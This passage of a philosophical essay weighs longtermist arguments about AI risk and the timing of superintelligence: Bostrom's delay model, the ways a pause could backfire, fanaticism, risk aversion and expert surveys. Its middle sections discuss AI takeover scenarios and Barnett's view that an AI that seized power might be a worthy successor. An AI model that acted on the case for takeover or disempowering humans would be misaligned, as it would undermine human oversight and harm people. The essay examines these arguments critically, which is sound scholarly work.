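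But a one in 2,000 chance of a future worth 10,000*v* only doubles the value of survival. To reach the trillions of lives in the largest estimates, longtermists need reasons to expect enormous populations as well as safety. Whether anyone should act on very small chances of such a future is a separate problem for decision theory.

### Whether the future will be good

A vast future is worth protecting only if it is good on balance. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may have no idea whether it will be. In the strong form of cluelessness, they know nothing about the balance of good and bad thousands or millions of years from now. Any good future is then as likely as an equally bad one, so the two cancel out and the far future has an expected value of zero. In the weak form, people know something, but so little that they should adjust their calculations to account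 for their ignorance.

The preprint's evidence comes mostly from the poor record of long-term forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic predictions for 20 years, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. Most projections of climate and population stop within about a century. According to the preprint, human lives have improved and people now show moral concern for more of their fellow beings, but it is doubtful that anyone can extend these trends over a million years. Estimates of the future's value also tend to leave out animals and other non-human beings, whose suffering could change the result.

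Under strong cluelessness, the benefit of preventing extinction is roughly limited to saving the people it would have killed. Reducing the risk by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. If that reduction costs $1 billion, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as the same amount spent on bednets. The preprint also concludes that some global health charities would be more cost-effective.

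This conclusion depends on the odds being almost exactly even. Suppose that the future will contain either a hundred trillion good lives or a hundred trillion equally bad ones, and that someone thinks the good future is 51% likely. The expected value of the future is then 2% of what it would be if the good future were certain, so $100 saves the equivalent of two lives, still 80 times as many as it would save if spent on bednets. Tetlock's results show that experts are bad at predicting particular events, not that a good future and a bad one are equally probable.

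Chappell argues that even someone who takes cluelessness seriously should usually ignore it. Good government seems more likely to help the distant future than to harm it, and nuclear war seems more likely to harm it. Even if people might know nothing at all about such effects, they should act on these judgements as long as the judgements have some chance of being right, because complete ignorance would give them no reason to do otherwise.

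A commenter replied that this works only if people can give their uncertainty an exact probability. Someone might only be able to say that the chance of a good future is between 30% and 70%. The expected value of survival then ranges from very negative to very positive, and a slight reason for optimism still leaves zero well inside that range. Chappell's reply gives this person no reason to favour either survival or extinction for the sake of the far future, although they would still have every reason to save the people alive now.

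### Improving the future as well as protecting it

If the quality of the future is so uncertain, improving it may do as much good as making sure that it happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates these two effects. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that changes them from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ has a total effect of

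(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

In the essay's example of an authoritarian world government that prevents bioterrorism, the greater chance of survival adds 1 and the lower quality of the future subtracts 5. Bostrom's maxipok rule counts only the first effect. This omission can be serious, because if humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, making the future 1.25% better does as much good as raising that chance by one percentage point.

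Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, and nobody could do anything to produce one in between. This might be true if every reasonably good civilisation eventually discovers what is best and does it, but the essay argues that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. It might also be true if value has an upper limit that any thriving society would come close to. In that case, the essay argues, there is probably no matching limit on how bad things can get, so even a tiny chance of a hellish future could make survival bad in expectation.

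It is also possible that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so that only futures devoted to it matter. The essay leaves this open, but notes that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. The value of the whole future would then depend on how much of space belonged to groups that used it well, and could fall anywhere between the extremes.

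An improvement has to last to matter on this scale. The essay suggests that an AI with human-level abilities could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals. Star systems may also be easy to defend, so whoever settles them first could keep them. According to the essay, permanent arrangements of this kind are at least as likely this century as extinction. But extinction would end any such improvement. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, the improvement lasts about 500 years on average, so these proposals depend on the risk falling after a time of perils as much as efforts to prevent extinction do.

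The essay suggests delaying human-level AI through international agreements or limits on computing power, to give people more time to decide what kind of future they want. It also suggests preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AI. If the future is long, a slowdown that achieved both would have value beyond its effect on existential risk.

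## Whether an AI catastrophe loses the future, and whether delay prevents it

The calculations so far have treated an AI catastrophe as a total loss. That assumption is fair for an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves no civilisation behind, but a superintelligent AI that killed or disempowered humanity would still exist and might settle the galaxy. If what it built there was valuable, premise 3, that a takeover would forfeit nearly all of the future's value, would be wrong. Premise 4, that caution lowers the total chance of losing the future, could fail because humanity faces other dangers while it waits, or because a badly designed pause could make AI itself more dangerous.

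### AIs as successors to humanity

In February 2025 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argued that longtermists who want to delay AI misapply *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom's conclusion fits a disaster that leaves the universe empty, because no ordinary delay could lose as much value as that would. Barnett argued that intelligent beings could still fill the universe after an AI takeover, and that an impartial utilitarian has no reason to care whether they are biological. He compared a takeover to one generation replacing another. Everyone alive today will die, and people not yet born will run the world by their own values, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the future worthless.

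Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, but he puts the loss at about eight billion lives rather than the 10⁵² in Bostrom's largest estimate. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which many utilitarians reject as arbitrary.

This is unfair to many longtermists. Some hope for a future populated mainly by emulated people, meaning copies of human minds that run on computers. Barnett answers that they still favour minds descended from ours. But the definition of existential risk in *Beyond Existential Risk* already allows for worthy successors, so someone can accept it without caring about the human species for its own sake. The disagreement is then about how likely an AI that took over would be to be a worthy successor.

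The same definition seems to make premise 3 true automatically, since a takeover that preserved most of the future's value would not count as an existential catastrophe. The problem is then with the probabilities, because many estimates of AI risk concern human extinction or loss of control. If some takeovers would turn out well, these estimates overstate the chance of losing the future. Estimates of extinction alone could also understate it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and survivors whom an AI kept alive like giant pandas would still have lost nearly everything their descendants might have achieved.

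### How good an AI-run future would have to be

Let *s* be the value of a future run by AIs that seized power, as a share of the value of a future that humans shaped. Premise 3 assumes that *s* is close to zero. If it isn't, cutting the chance of a takeover by *r* saves only *r* × (1 − *s*) of the future's value.

With a billion years ahead, the delay rule implied that a one-percentage-point cut in risk was worth 10 million years of waiting. The cut is worth 5 million years if an AI-run future would be half as good as a human one, and still worth 100,000 years if it would be 99% as good. If lost time is the sole drawback of delay, Barnett's argument works only when the AI-run future is better than the human one or almost exactly equal to it in value.

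Barnett thinks a future run by AIs might be better than one run by humans. If AIs could be expected to produce 1% more value than humans, *s* would be 1.01, and the same arithmetic would favour letting the takeover happen. He argues that nobody has shown *s* to be below one and that longtermists usually assume this without argument, though he doesn't claim to know that it is above one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI-run future would be worthless, a 40% chance that it would be as good as a human one, and a 20% chance that it would be twice as good. The expected value of *s* is then 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. This person rejects premise 3, since they expect a takeover to lose only a fifth of the future's value, but under the delay rule they should still wait 2 million years to cut the risk by one percentage point.

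### Reasons to expect less from AIs that seize power

Most utilitarians would see no value in an AI-run future if nobody in it was conscious. Barnett thinks advanced AIs probably would be conscious. Many people believe both humans and octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different nervous systems, it may not be rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer could in principle process information the same way.

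Sceptics reply that being good at achieving goals may not require consciousness. Evolution might have used consciousness to solve problems that engineers would solve another way. But even a 30% chance that AIs lack consciousness would reduce *s* only to 0.7, if conscious AIs mattered as much as people do. Barnett adds that AIs might be more conscious than humans, which would raise *s* again.

A future that humans control might also be populated mostly by digital minds, so uncertainty about whether such minds would be conscious affects it too. But people who cared about the answer could investigate it before filling a galaxy with machines, while an AI that did not care would have no reason to.

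An AI that took over might also have goals that seem pointless. The stock example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett considers this unlikely because developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even an AI with faulty goals would probably have absorbed human ideas about what is worthwhile. He also argues that satisfying a strange desire can be good for whoever has it. He sees no great moral difference between a person who wants a luxury watch and a conscious AI that wants a paperclip.

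But a civilisation that creates value only as a by-product may create much less than one that tries to create it. Suppose the best use of resources does a thousand times as much good as an ordinary use. If humans devoted 1% of their resources to the best use, that 1% would do about ten times as much good as all the rest. An AI-run future in which every resource went to ordinary uses would then be worth only about 9% as much as the human one. This calculation assumes that some people would use their share of the future very well and that others would let them.

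Barnett doubts that they would. Few humans are utilitarians, and most of the conscious creatures people deliberately create, apart from their own children, are animals they intend to eat. He expects people with powerful, obedient AIs to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, he says he has little faith in human kindness compared with that of an unaligned AI. If he is right, a human future would also produce most of its value by accident, and the gap in value between it and an unaligned AI's future would shrink.

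Farming is also evidence that indifference can cause vast suffering, and an AI may be more indifferent than people. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour. An AI that built billions of robots or simpler programs to work for it might give them something like pain if this made them work better. It might also lack the empathy that sometimes restrains humans. In that case *s* could be negative. If an AI-run future were as bad as a human one would be good, *s* would be −1, and preventing a takeover would be worth twice as much as premise 3 implies.

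There is also a selection effect, because the AIs in question are those that would take power without permission, perhaps by killing people. An AI willing to do this to eight billion humans would be unlikely to treat other minds well when they got in its way. Barnett can point out that human conquerors have sometimes had decent descendants, but a superintelligence that kept exact copies of itself might preserve bad values for as long as civilisation lasted.

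If humans remain in control, they could still choose AI successors later, after finding out whether AIs are conscious and what they want. Nobody could reverse an AI takeover. Barnett replies that the option to choose later is valuable only if humans would use it wisely, and that keeping humans in charge might entrench human selfishness. That possibility makes waiting less valuable, but waiting would still have some value unless humans were no more likely to choose well than an AI that had seized power.

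In the end he suspends judgement, because there is so little evidence about the goals of future AIs. He warns that anyone who commits to delay because it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming will keep changing course as new arguments appear. That is sensible advice for most decisions, but less so for irreversible ones. Researchers can study how AIs acquire their goals, and the prospect of learning more is normally a reason to put off a permanent choice. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much would be lost by waiting.

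### Counting the far future on both sides

In January 2026 Barnett added that people rarely appeal to the far future when they debate anything except AI. Barnett is broadly right about public debate. Governments plan climate policy many decades ahead and plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, but these periods are far too short to support the calculations in *Astronomical Waste*.

He is less right about longtermists, since Greaves and MacAskill apply the same population estimates to pandemics and asteroids. When people use an argument selectively, that is a good reason to suspect them of bias, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI, because they could be consistent by applying it to everything else too.

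People who want to speed AI up also have to treat the far future consistently. Faster development might lead to space settlement or end some other danger sooner, but anyone who counts these long-run benefits must also count the chance that haste produces a worthless or cruel future. Those who find the far future too uncertain to count have to leave it out entirely, so they cannot treat a flourishing AI civilisation as compensation for human extinction. Barnett mostly takes this second approach and bases his positive case for speed on what AI could do for people alive now.

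### Weighing AI risk against other risks

On the impersonal view, the total risk from every source is what matters. A well-behaved superintelligence might reduce that risk by protecting humanity from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, which continue while people wait for AI to become safer.

Bostrom cites a simple model of this problem that Damon Binder published in 2021. Suppose humanity waits *T* years before it launches a superintelligent AI. Let *b* be the yearly background risk that a successful launch would end, and *p*(*T*) the chance that a launch after *T* years causes a catastrophe. The chance of getting through both dangers is

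(1 − *b*)^*T* × (1 − *p*(*T*)).

Waiting makes the first factor smaller and the second one larger. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a relative rate of *b* per year.

In this example with invented numbers, the risk from launching AI today is 10%, and safety research halves it every ten years. The table gives the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch.

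| Years of waiting | Background risk of 0.1% a year | Background risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 79.7% |
| 28 | 95.8% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |

If the background risk of some other catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait about 28 years before launching. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to about 90.7%, a proportional gain of roughly 0.7%, which easily outweighs the background risk. After 28 years, the AI risk has fallen to 1.4%, and the gain from waiting longer no longer exceeds the background risk. If the background risk is 1% a year, even the first year's gain is too small, and humanity should launch at once.

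A risk of 1% a year is extremely high, since it compounds to 63% over a century. If the background risk is 20% a century, the level in many of Thorstad's examples, the best wait is about 17 years. Thorstad's figure includes risk from AI, so the background risk from other sources would be lower and the best wait longer. If natural hazards were the only other danger, at Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 a century, the best wait would be about 128 years.

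Even that is very short compared with the 10 million years in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He asked how much delay a given cut in total risk would justify, but background risk makes it hard to achieve such a cut by waiting. In a billion-year future, each year of delay loses one billionth of the time, but a background risk of 0.1% a year loses an expected one thousandth of it, a million times more. By the impersonal standard, background risk is therefore a far better argument against long delays than lost time.

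The best wait is longest when safety research advances at a moderate pace. Assume again that the background risk is 0.1% a year and the starting AI risk is 10%. If research halves the AI risk every two years, humanity should wait only about ten years, because the work is soon done. If halving the risk takes 50 years, the best wait is about 29 years. If it takes a century, humanity should not wait at all, because each year of research reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his models of what is best for existing people, where long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate pace.

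Barnett's argument barely affects the case for accepting lost time under the delay rule, but in this model it can defeat the case for accepting a substantial background risk. If an AI-run future would be half as valuable as a human one (*s* = 0.5), the best wait in the 0.1% case falls from 28 years to 18. If *s* is 0.8, as for the person with mixed views above, it falls to five years. If *s* is above about 0.86, humanity should launch immediately, because a takeover would leave fairly good successors, while a pandemic that killed everyone would leave none.

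The model simplifies by treating every surviving future as equally good, whatever its institutions, and by assuming that a successful AI would permanently end the background risk, as in the more hopeful versions of the time of perils. It also assumes that this risk stays constant until then, but Bostrom points out that systems just short of superintelligence might destabilise the world, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If so, the later part of a pause would be more dangerous than the past few decades.

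It also assumes that someone knows the AI risk and can fix the launch date in advance. Bostrom builds a version in which nobody knows the risk at the start, and developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk that remains, so very dangerous systems usually fail and moderately dangerous ones often pass. The best plan is then to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. This is better than any fixed date, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

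Bostrom's calculations count only existing people, so none of this settles the question from the impersonal view. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to analyse the impersonal case too but left it out to keep the paper from getting longer, and that he may never write it.

### How a pause could raise the risk

In the model, waiting always makes AI safer. A real pause might not, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Several would change who builds the technology. Work might continue in secret or move to countries less willing to cooperate. If a government exempted national security, its armed forces might take over research that companies had done in public, and they might face less outside scrutiny and perhaps be less skilled at making AI safe. Countries that signed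 an international agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.

In the invented example, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a successful five-year pause raises the chance of survival from 90% to 92.5%. If the pause instead let a careless developer take the lead, and that developer's AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival would be about 80%. The pause is therefore worth attempting only if the chance of a careless developer taking the lead is below 19%.

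A pause in training advanced AI might also end in a sudden jump in capabilities if computing power accumulated and others kept improving chips and algorithms in the meantime. That jump might be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would have lost the chance to learn from a series of weaker systems. In the extreme case, people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could control their use.

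These dangers are hard to reduce at the same time. A treaty that stops only the largest training runs is easier to enforce, but it lets algorithms and chips improve. A treaty that also covers research into algorithms would need much closer surveillance of researchers, and Bostrom worries that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. As with the world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the loss of freedom could outweigh the reduction in risk.

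A pause might also last too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. They might find a new reason to postpone the launch each time the date arrived. This could happen even if each group of leaders reasoned consistently, because leaders who are neither very old nor very ill have less to lose by waiting, and younger people in the same position would replace them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a pause controlled by a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. If permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, a chance of about 2.7% that the pause became permanent would cancel its whole benefit in the five-year example.

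Other effects are political. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to accept another when it was needed. Campaigners who predicted a catastrophe that never came would find it harder to be taken seriously next time. Poorly written rules might keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing the main risks. AI companies might respond to a hostile campaign by uniting against their critics and sidelining their own safety researchers. A long recession could make countries see the world as a contest over shrinking resources.

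Bostrom calls these outcomes quite plausible but assigns them no probabilities, and some could also happen without a pause. Rival countries are already competing over AI, and companies already have reasons to play down its dangers. Concern about a particular pause should therefore depend on how much it would add to these problems. Bostrom also notes that a campaign that failed to secure a pause could still have benefits, such as more money for safety research as a compromise.

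Such difficulties do not rule out a slowdown from the outset. AI Impacts' older essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes AI safety researchers for a double standard. They respond to enormous technical problems with enormous effort, but treat the obstacles to slowing AI as a reason to drop the idea. The essay takes no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but offers "probably" as a first guess that needs a good deal of further thought.

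### When a pause would do most good

A pause of the same length can reduce risk by very different amounts, depending on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again as they solved the easier problems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research takes ten years to halve a 10% risk before such a system exists, but only one year afterwards. A one-year pause would cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points if it came before the system existed and by 5 points if it came after.

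Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach this capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper among them. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

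The slogan's advice to pause late fits the impersonal view better than its advice to hurry beforehand. A late pause is attractive on either view because it improves safety while giving up little. The case for hurrying rests mainly on the deaths and lost benefits that existing people would suffer in the meantime. On the impersonal view, these count for little beside the far future, so a longtermist needs a different reason to hurry, such as a high background risk. In the invented example, even an early year of waiting removes 0.7 percentage points of AI risk and adds about 0.1 points of background risk, so this longtermist would go slowly in the early stage too.

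A late pause also depends on who can stop. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. No government has to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. ChinaTalk also estimates that the American lead over China is short. If research at that stage halved the risk every year, using up a six-month lead would lower a 10% risk to about 7%. If halving the risk took ten years, the same lead would lower it only to 9.7%.

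A longer pause requires government action, which again risks militarisation and indefinite extension. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long or become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has turned the public against the idea of superintelligence. In theory, rules that let developers proceed once they meet a safety standard might be better than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could define the standard precisely enough. A worldwide ban with proper inspections would prevent some of the evasion that national bans invite, but it would be the hardest to end, because no one would be left outside it to continue development.

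He suggests a more limited agreement between the US and China if neither has a large enough lead to pause alone. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period just before dangerous systems arrived, and inspectors might check that their biggest data centres were idle. The pause would deal with the race between the two countries, but it would be far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. It would therefore be enough only if safety research during it went as quickly as Bostrom hopes.

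## Whether tiny probabilities should decide

An agreement between two governments might cut the risk from AI by several percentage points, while a single donor can hardly change it. Under premise 5, both should choose whatever has the highest expected value. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, a donor with $4,000 can buy bednets and save about one life, or pay for AI safety research and get a one in 25 billion chance of saving a hundred trillion lives. The research has an expected value of 4,000 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value will fund it, although the money will almost certainly make no difference.

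Greaves and MacAskill say they could drop most of their working assumptions and still reach their conclusion. The exception is their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities, which they think may be essential.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Suppose a stranger asks the same donor for the $4,000 and promises to save 10³⁰ lives by magic in return. The donor thinks the stranger has a one in 10²⁵ chance of succeeding. Paying him would save 100,000 lives in expectation, 25 times as many as funding the safety research. If the donor thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a life of faith.

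A donor can reply that bigger promises deserve less belief. If the donor's confidence falls faster than the promised payoff grows, the expected value never gets large. This is a good answer to someone who can name any payoff, but it does not help when independent evidence supports both the tiny probability and the enormous payoff.

Fanaticism, in philosophy, means letting a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh a certain, moderate good. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard it is to avoid. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange again offers ten times as many years, with a probability about 0.1% lower than the last. After 50,000 exchanges, her chance of living another day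 is less than one in 10²¹.

If every exchange is an improvement, and improvements add up, the last ticket is better than the first. Hayden Wilkinson accepts this kind of conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Anyone who rejects it has to say where the woman should stop. At that point she would turn down any amount of extra life to avoid reducing her chance of getting what she already has by one thousandth. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that allow this timid.

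She could also say that each exchange is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first. Her preferences would then be circular, and someone could charge her a small fee for each exchange until she held the first ticket again.

Wilkinson gives another argument against timidity. The simplest timid theories hold that additional value matters less the more value the world already contains. Whether to take a gamble can then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, or live in galaxies that nobody on Earth can affect. It seems absurd that a donor would need to know these numbers before choosing a charity.

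Fanaticism has another problem besides muggers. It implies that any chance of producing infinite value, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. A consistent fanatic might therefore neglect both bednets and AI safety to look for a way to make happy lives last forever. The populations in longtermist estimates are enormous but finite, so they would no longer determine which action is best.

### Ignoring small probabilities

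In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes the more direct solution of treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The idea goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The Comte de Buffon later suggested a threshold of one in 10,000 because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and men of that age did not worry about it. Monton's own threshold is one in two quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵), but he thinks reasonable people can choose different ones.

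Nobody has found a principled way to choose between these thresholds, and the choice matters a great deal here. Monton's threshold would justify ignoring the mugger but not the donor's one in 25 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is about 80,000 times the threshold. Buffon's would justify ignoring even the one in 100,000 reduction in risk that Greaves and MacAskill expect from a billion dollars of safety spending.

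Whether a possibility falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe it. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, but some order will certainly come up. A follower of Monton needs a rule for grouping outcomes to avoid ignoring all of them.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If a chemical gives each of 300 million people a one in 20,000 chance of dying, every individual risk is below Buffon's threshold, but about 15,000 people will die. A regulator can avoid overlooking these deaths by considering the chemical's total effect. This is reasonable, but it means a government may have to care about a risk that each citizen is entitled to ignore.

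### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

Someone might count every probability and still reject premise 5 because they dislike risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that a theory of which outcomes are best does not settle how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Most people think it reasonable to take 30 units of some good for certain rather than toss a coin for 100 or nothing, even if they value every unit equally and the toss has an expected value of 50. A risk-averse decision rule allows this choice by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

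Pettigrew applies such a rule to four possible futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end for humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The other three futures become more or less likely in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund has a far higher expected value, because a donation to it is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life.

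Nearly all of that gain comes from raising the probability of the long happy future by about one in ten billion. The donation also raises the probability of the long miserable future by about one in a trillion. The miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good, so a donor who gives the miserable future more than about 100 times as much weight as the happy one, relative to their probabilities, should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

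The argument requires only fairly ordinary risk aversion. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well, raised to a power *k*. When *k* is 1, the rule gives expected value. When *k* is 1.5, a one in 100,000 chance of the best outcome counts as only about one in 32 million. With Pettigrew's figures, hastening extinction becomes the best option once *k* is above about 1.4. Someone with that value of *k* would be indifferent between a coin toss for 100 units or nothing and about 38 units for certain, so anyone who prefers 30 for certain is more risk-averse than the argument requires.

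The result depends heavily on how unlikely Pettigrew makes the happy future. Suppose the happy future has a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, so the ratio between them is still 100 to 1. Hastening extinction is then best only if *k* is above 3, and someone that cautious would take 13 units for certain rather than toss the coin. A longtermist who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of flourishing can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

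The donor's options are also too limited. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. A campaign that made permanent tyranny even 1% less likely would do about a thousand times more to prevent that outcome, without making the happy future less likely. Pettigrew says the Happy Future Fund also works to improve future lives, but in his calculation it raises the chances of happiness and misery by the same proportion.

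It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew considers whether each person should use the same attitude in moral choices as in their own affairs, or whether everyone should use one that reflects the attitudes of all the people affected, which would probably be quite cautious. But people can be risk-averse about their own lives and still think morality requires them to give equal weight to equal chances of benefiting and harming strangers. They can also think nobody has the right to end humanity, whatever the result of the calculation.

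Pettigrew does not recommend ending humanity. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermist values or with judging acts by their outcomes, and he takes no position on which. When weighing caution about AI, a risk-averse longtermist should worry most about futures in which people live on in misery, and so has even more reason to fear a pause that leads to totalitarianism.

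### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Whether concern about AI is fanatical, or a case of Pascal's mugging as people often call it, depends on the probability that an action will prevent a catastrophe. Others reply that many researchers think a catastrophe is fairly likely, but that is a different probability. A donor can think that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that their donation has only a one in a billion chance of preventing this. In Pettigrew's example, the probability of extinction is one in 100, but a donation changes it by only one in 100,000.

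The table gives the chance that various actions prevent a catastrophe. The figures for a pause are invented, and the others come from Greaves and MacAskill's estimate.

| Action | Risk of an AI catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 10% | a tenth | 1 in 100 |
| A pause | 0.1% | a tenth | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion of safety spending | 0.1% | a hundredth | 1 in 100,000 |
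| A $4,000 donation | 0.1% | one part in 25 million | 1 in 25 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill use this difference in scale in their reply to the charge of fanaticism. They first point out that theories designed to avoid fanaticism have serious problems. They then argue that society's chances of influencing the far future are large enough that nobody would ordinarily ignore them. A cyclist who wears a helmet to guard against a one in a million chance of death is not a fanatic, and a billion dollars of safety spending is ten times more likely than that helmet to make a difference. They concede that the case is less clear for an individual.

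The comparison with cycling is only partly convincing. Helmets are certain to save some lives across millions of journeys, while humanity has only one future, which the billion dollars will probably not change. But governments prepare for dangers that may never happen, and few people would object to a one in 100,000 chance of preventing human extinction if it cost each person alive about 12 cents.

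It would be strange if the same spending were reasonable for a government but fanatical for the 250,000 donors who could pay for it with $4,000 each. If every donor ignored chances below one in a million, none of them would give, and together they would lose a one-in-100,000 chance. A donor who sees the gift as part of a joint effort has a good reason to contribute. That reason is weaker if the others are unlikely to do their share.

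The estimated size of the future also depends on a small probability. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even a one in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. The billion dollars would save those lives only if it prevented a catastrophe and humans then filled the galaxy, and the probability of both happening is about one in a billion. Someone who ignores chances that small has to rely on smaller estimates of the number of future lives, for which the doubts about population and later extinction risks matter more.

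### What experts think the risk is

Whether the case for a pause rests on a tiny probability depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The largest recent source of estimates is the fourth AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment, and that the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023.

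Researchers disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles of the 2024 answers were 1%, 10% and 25%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the question. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right would use the mean, which is well above the median because the most worried researchers gave such high estimates.

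Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some evidence against this bias. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

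The wording is a bigger problem. Nobody knows how the 10% divides between extinction and disempowerment, though AI Impacts sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

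Answers about small risks may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower, a reduction that would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that people who believed the risk was that small would normally have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. This is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it does not show which way of asking produces more accurate answers.

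A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute answered a narrower question in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
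| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

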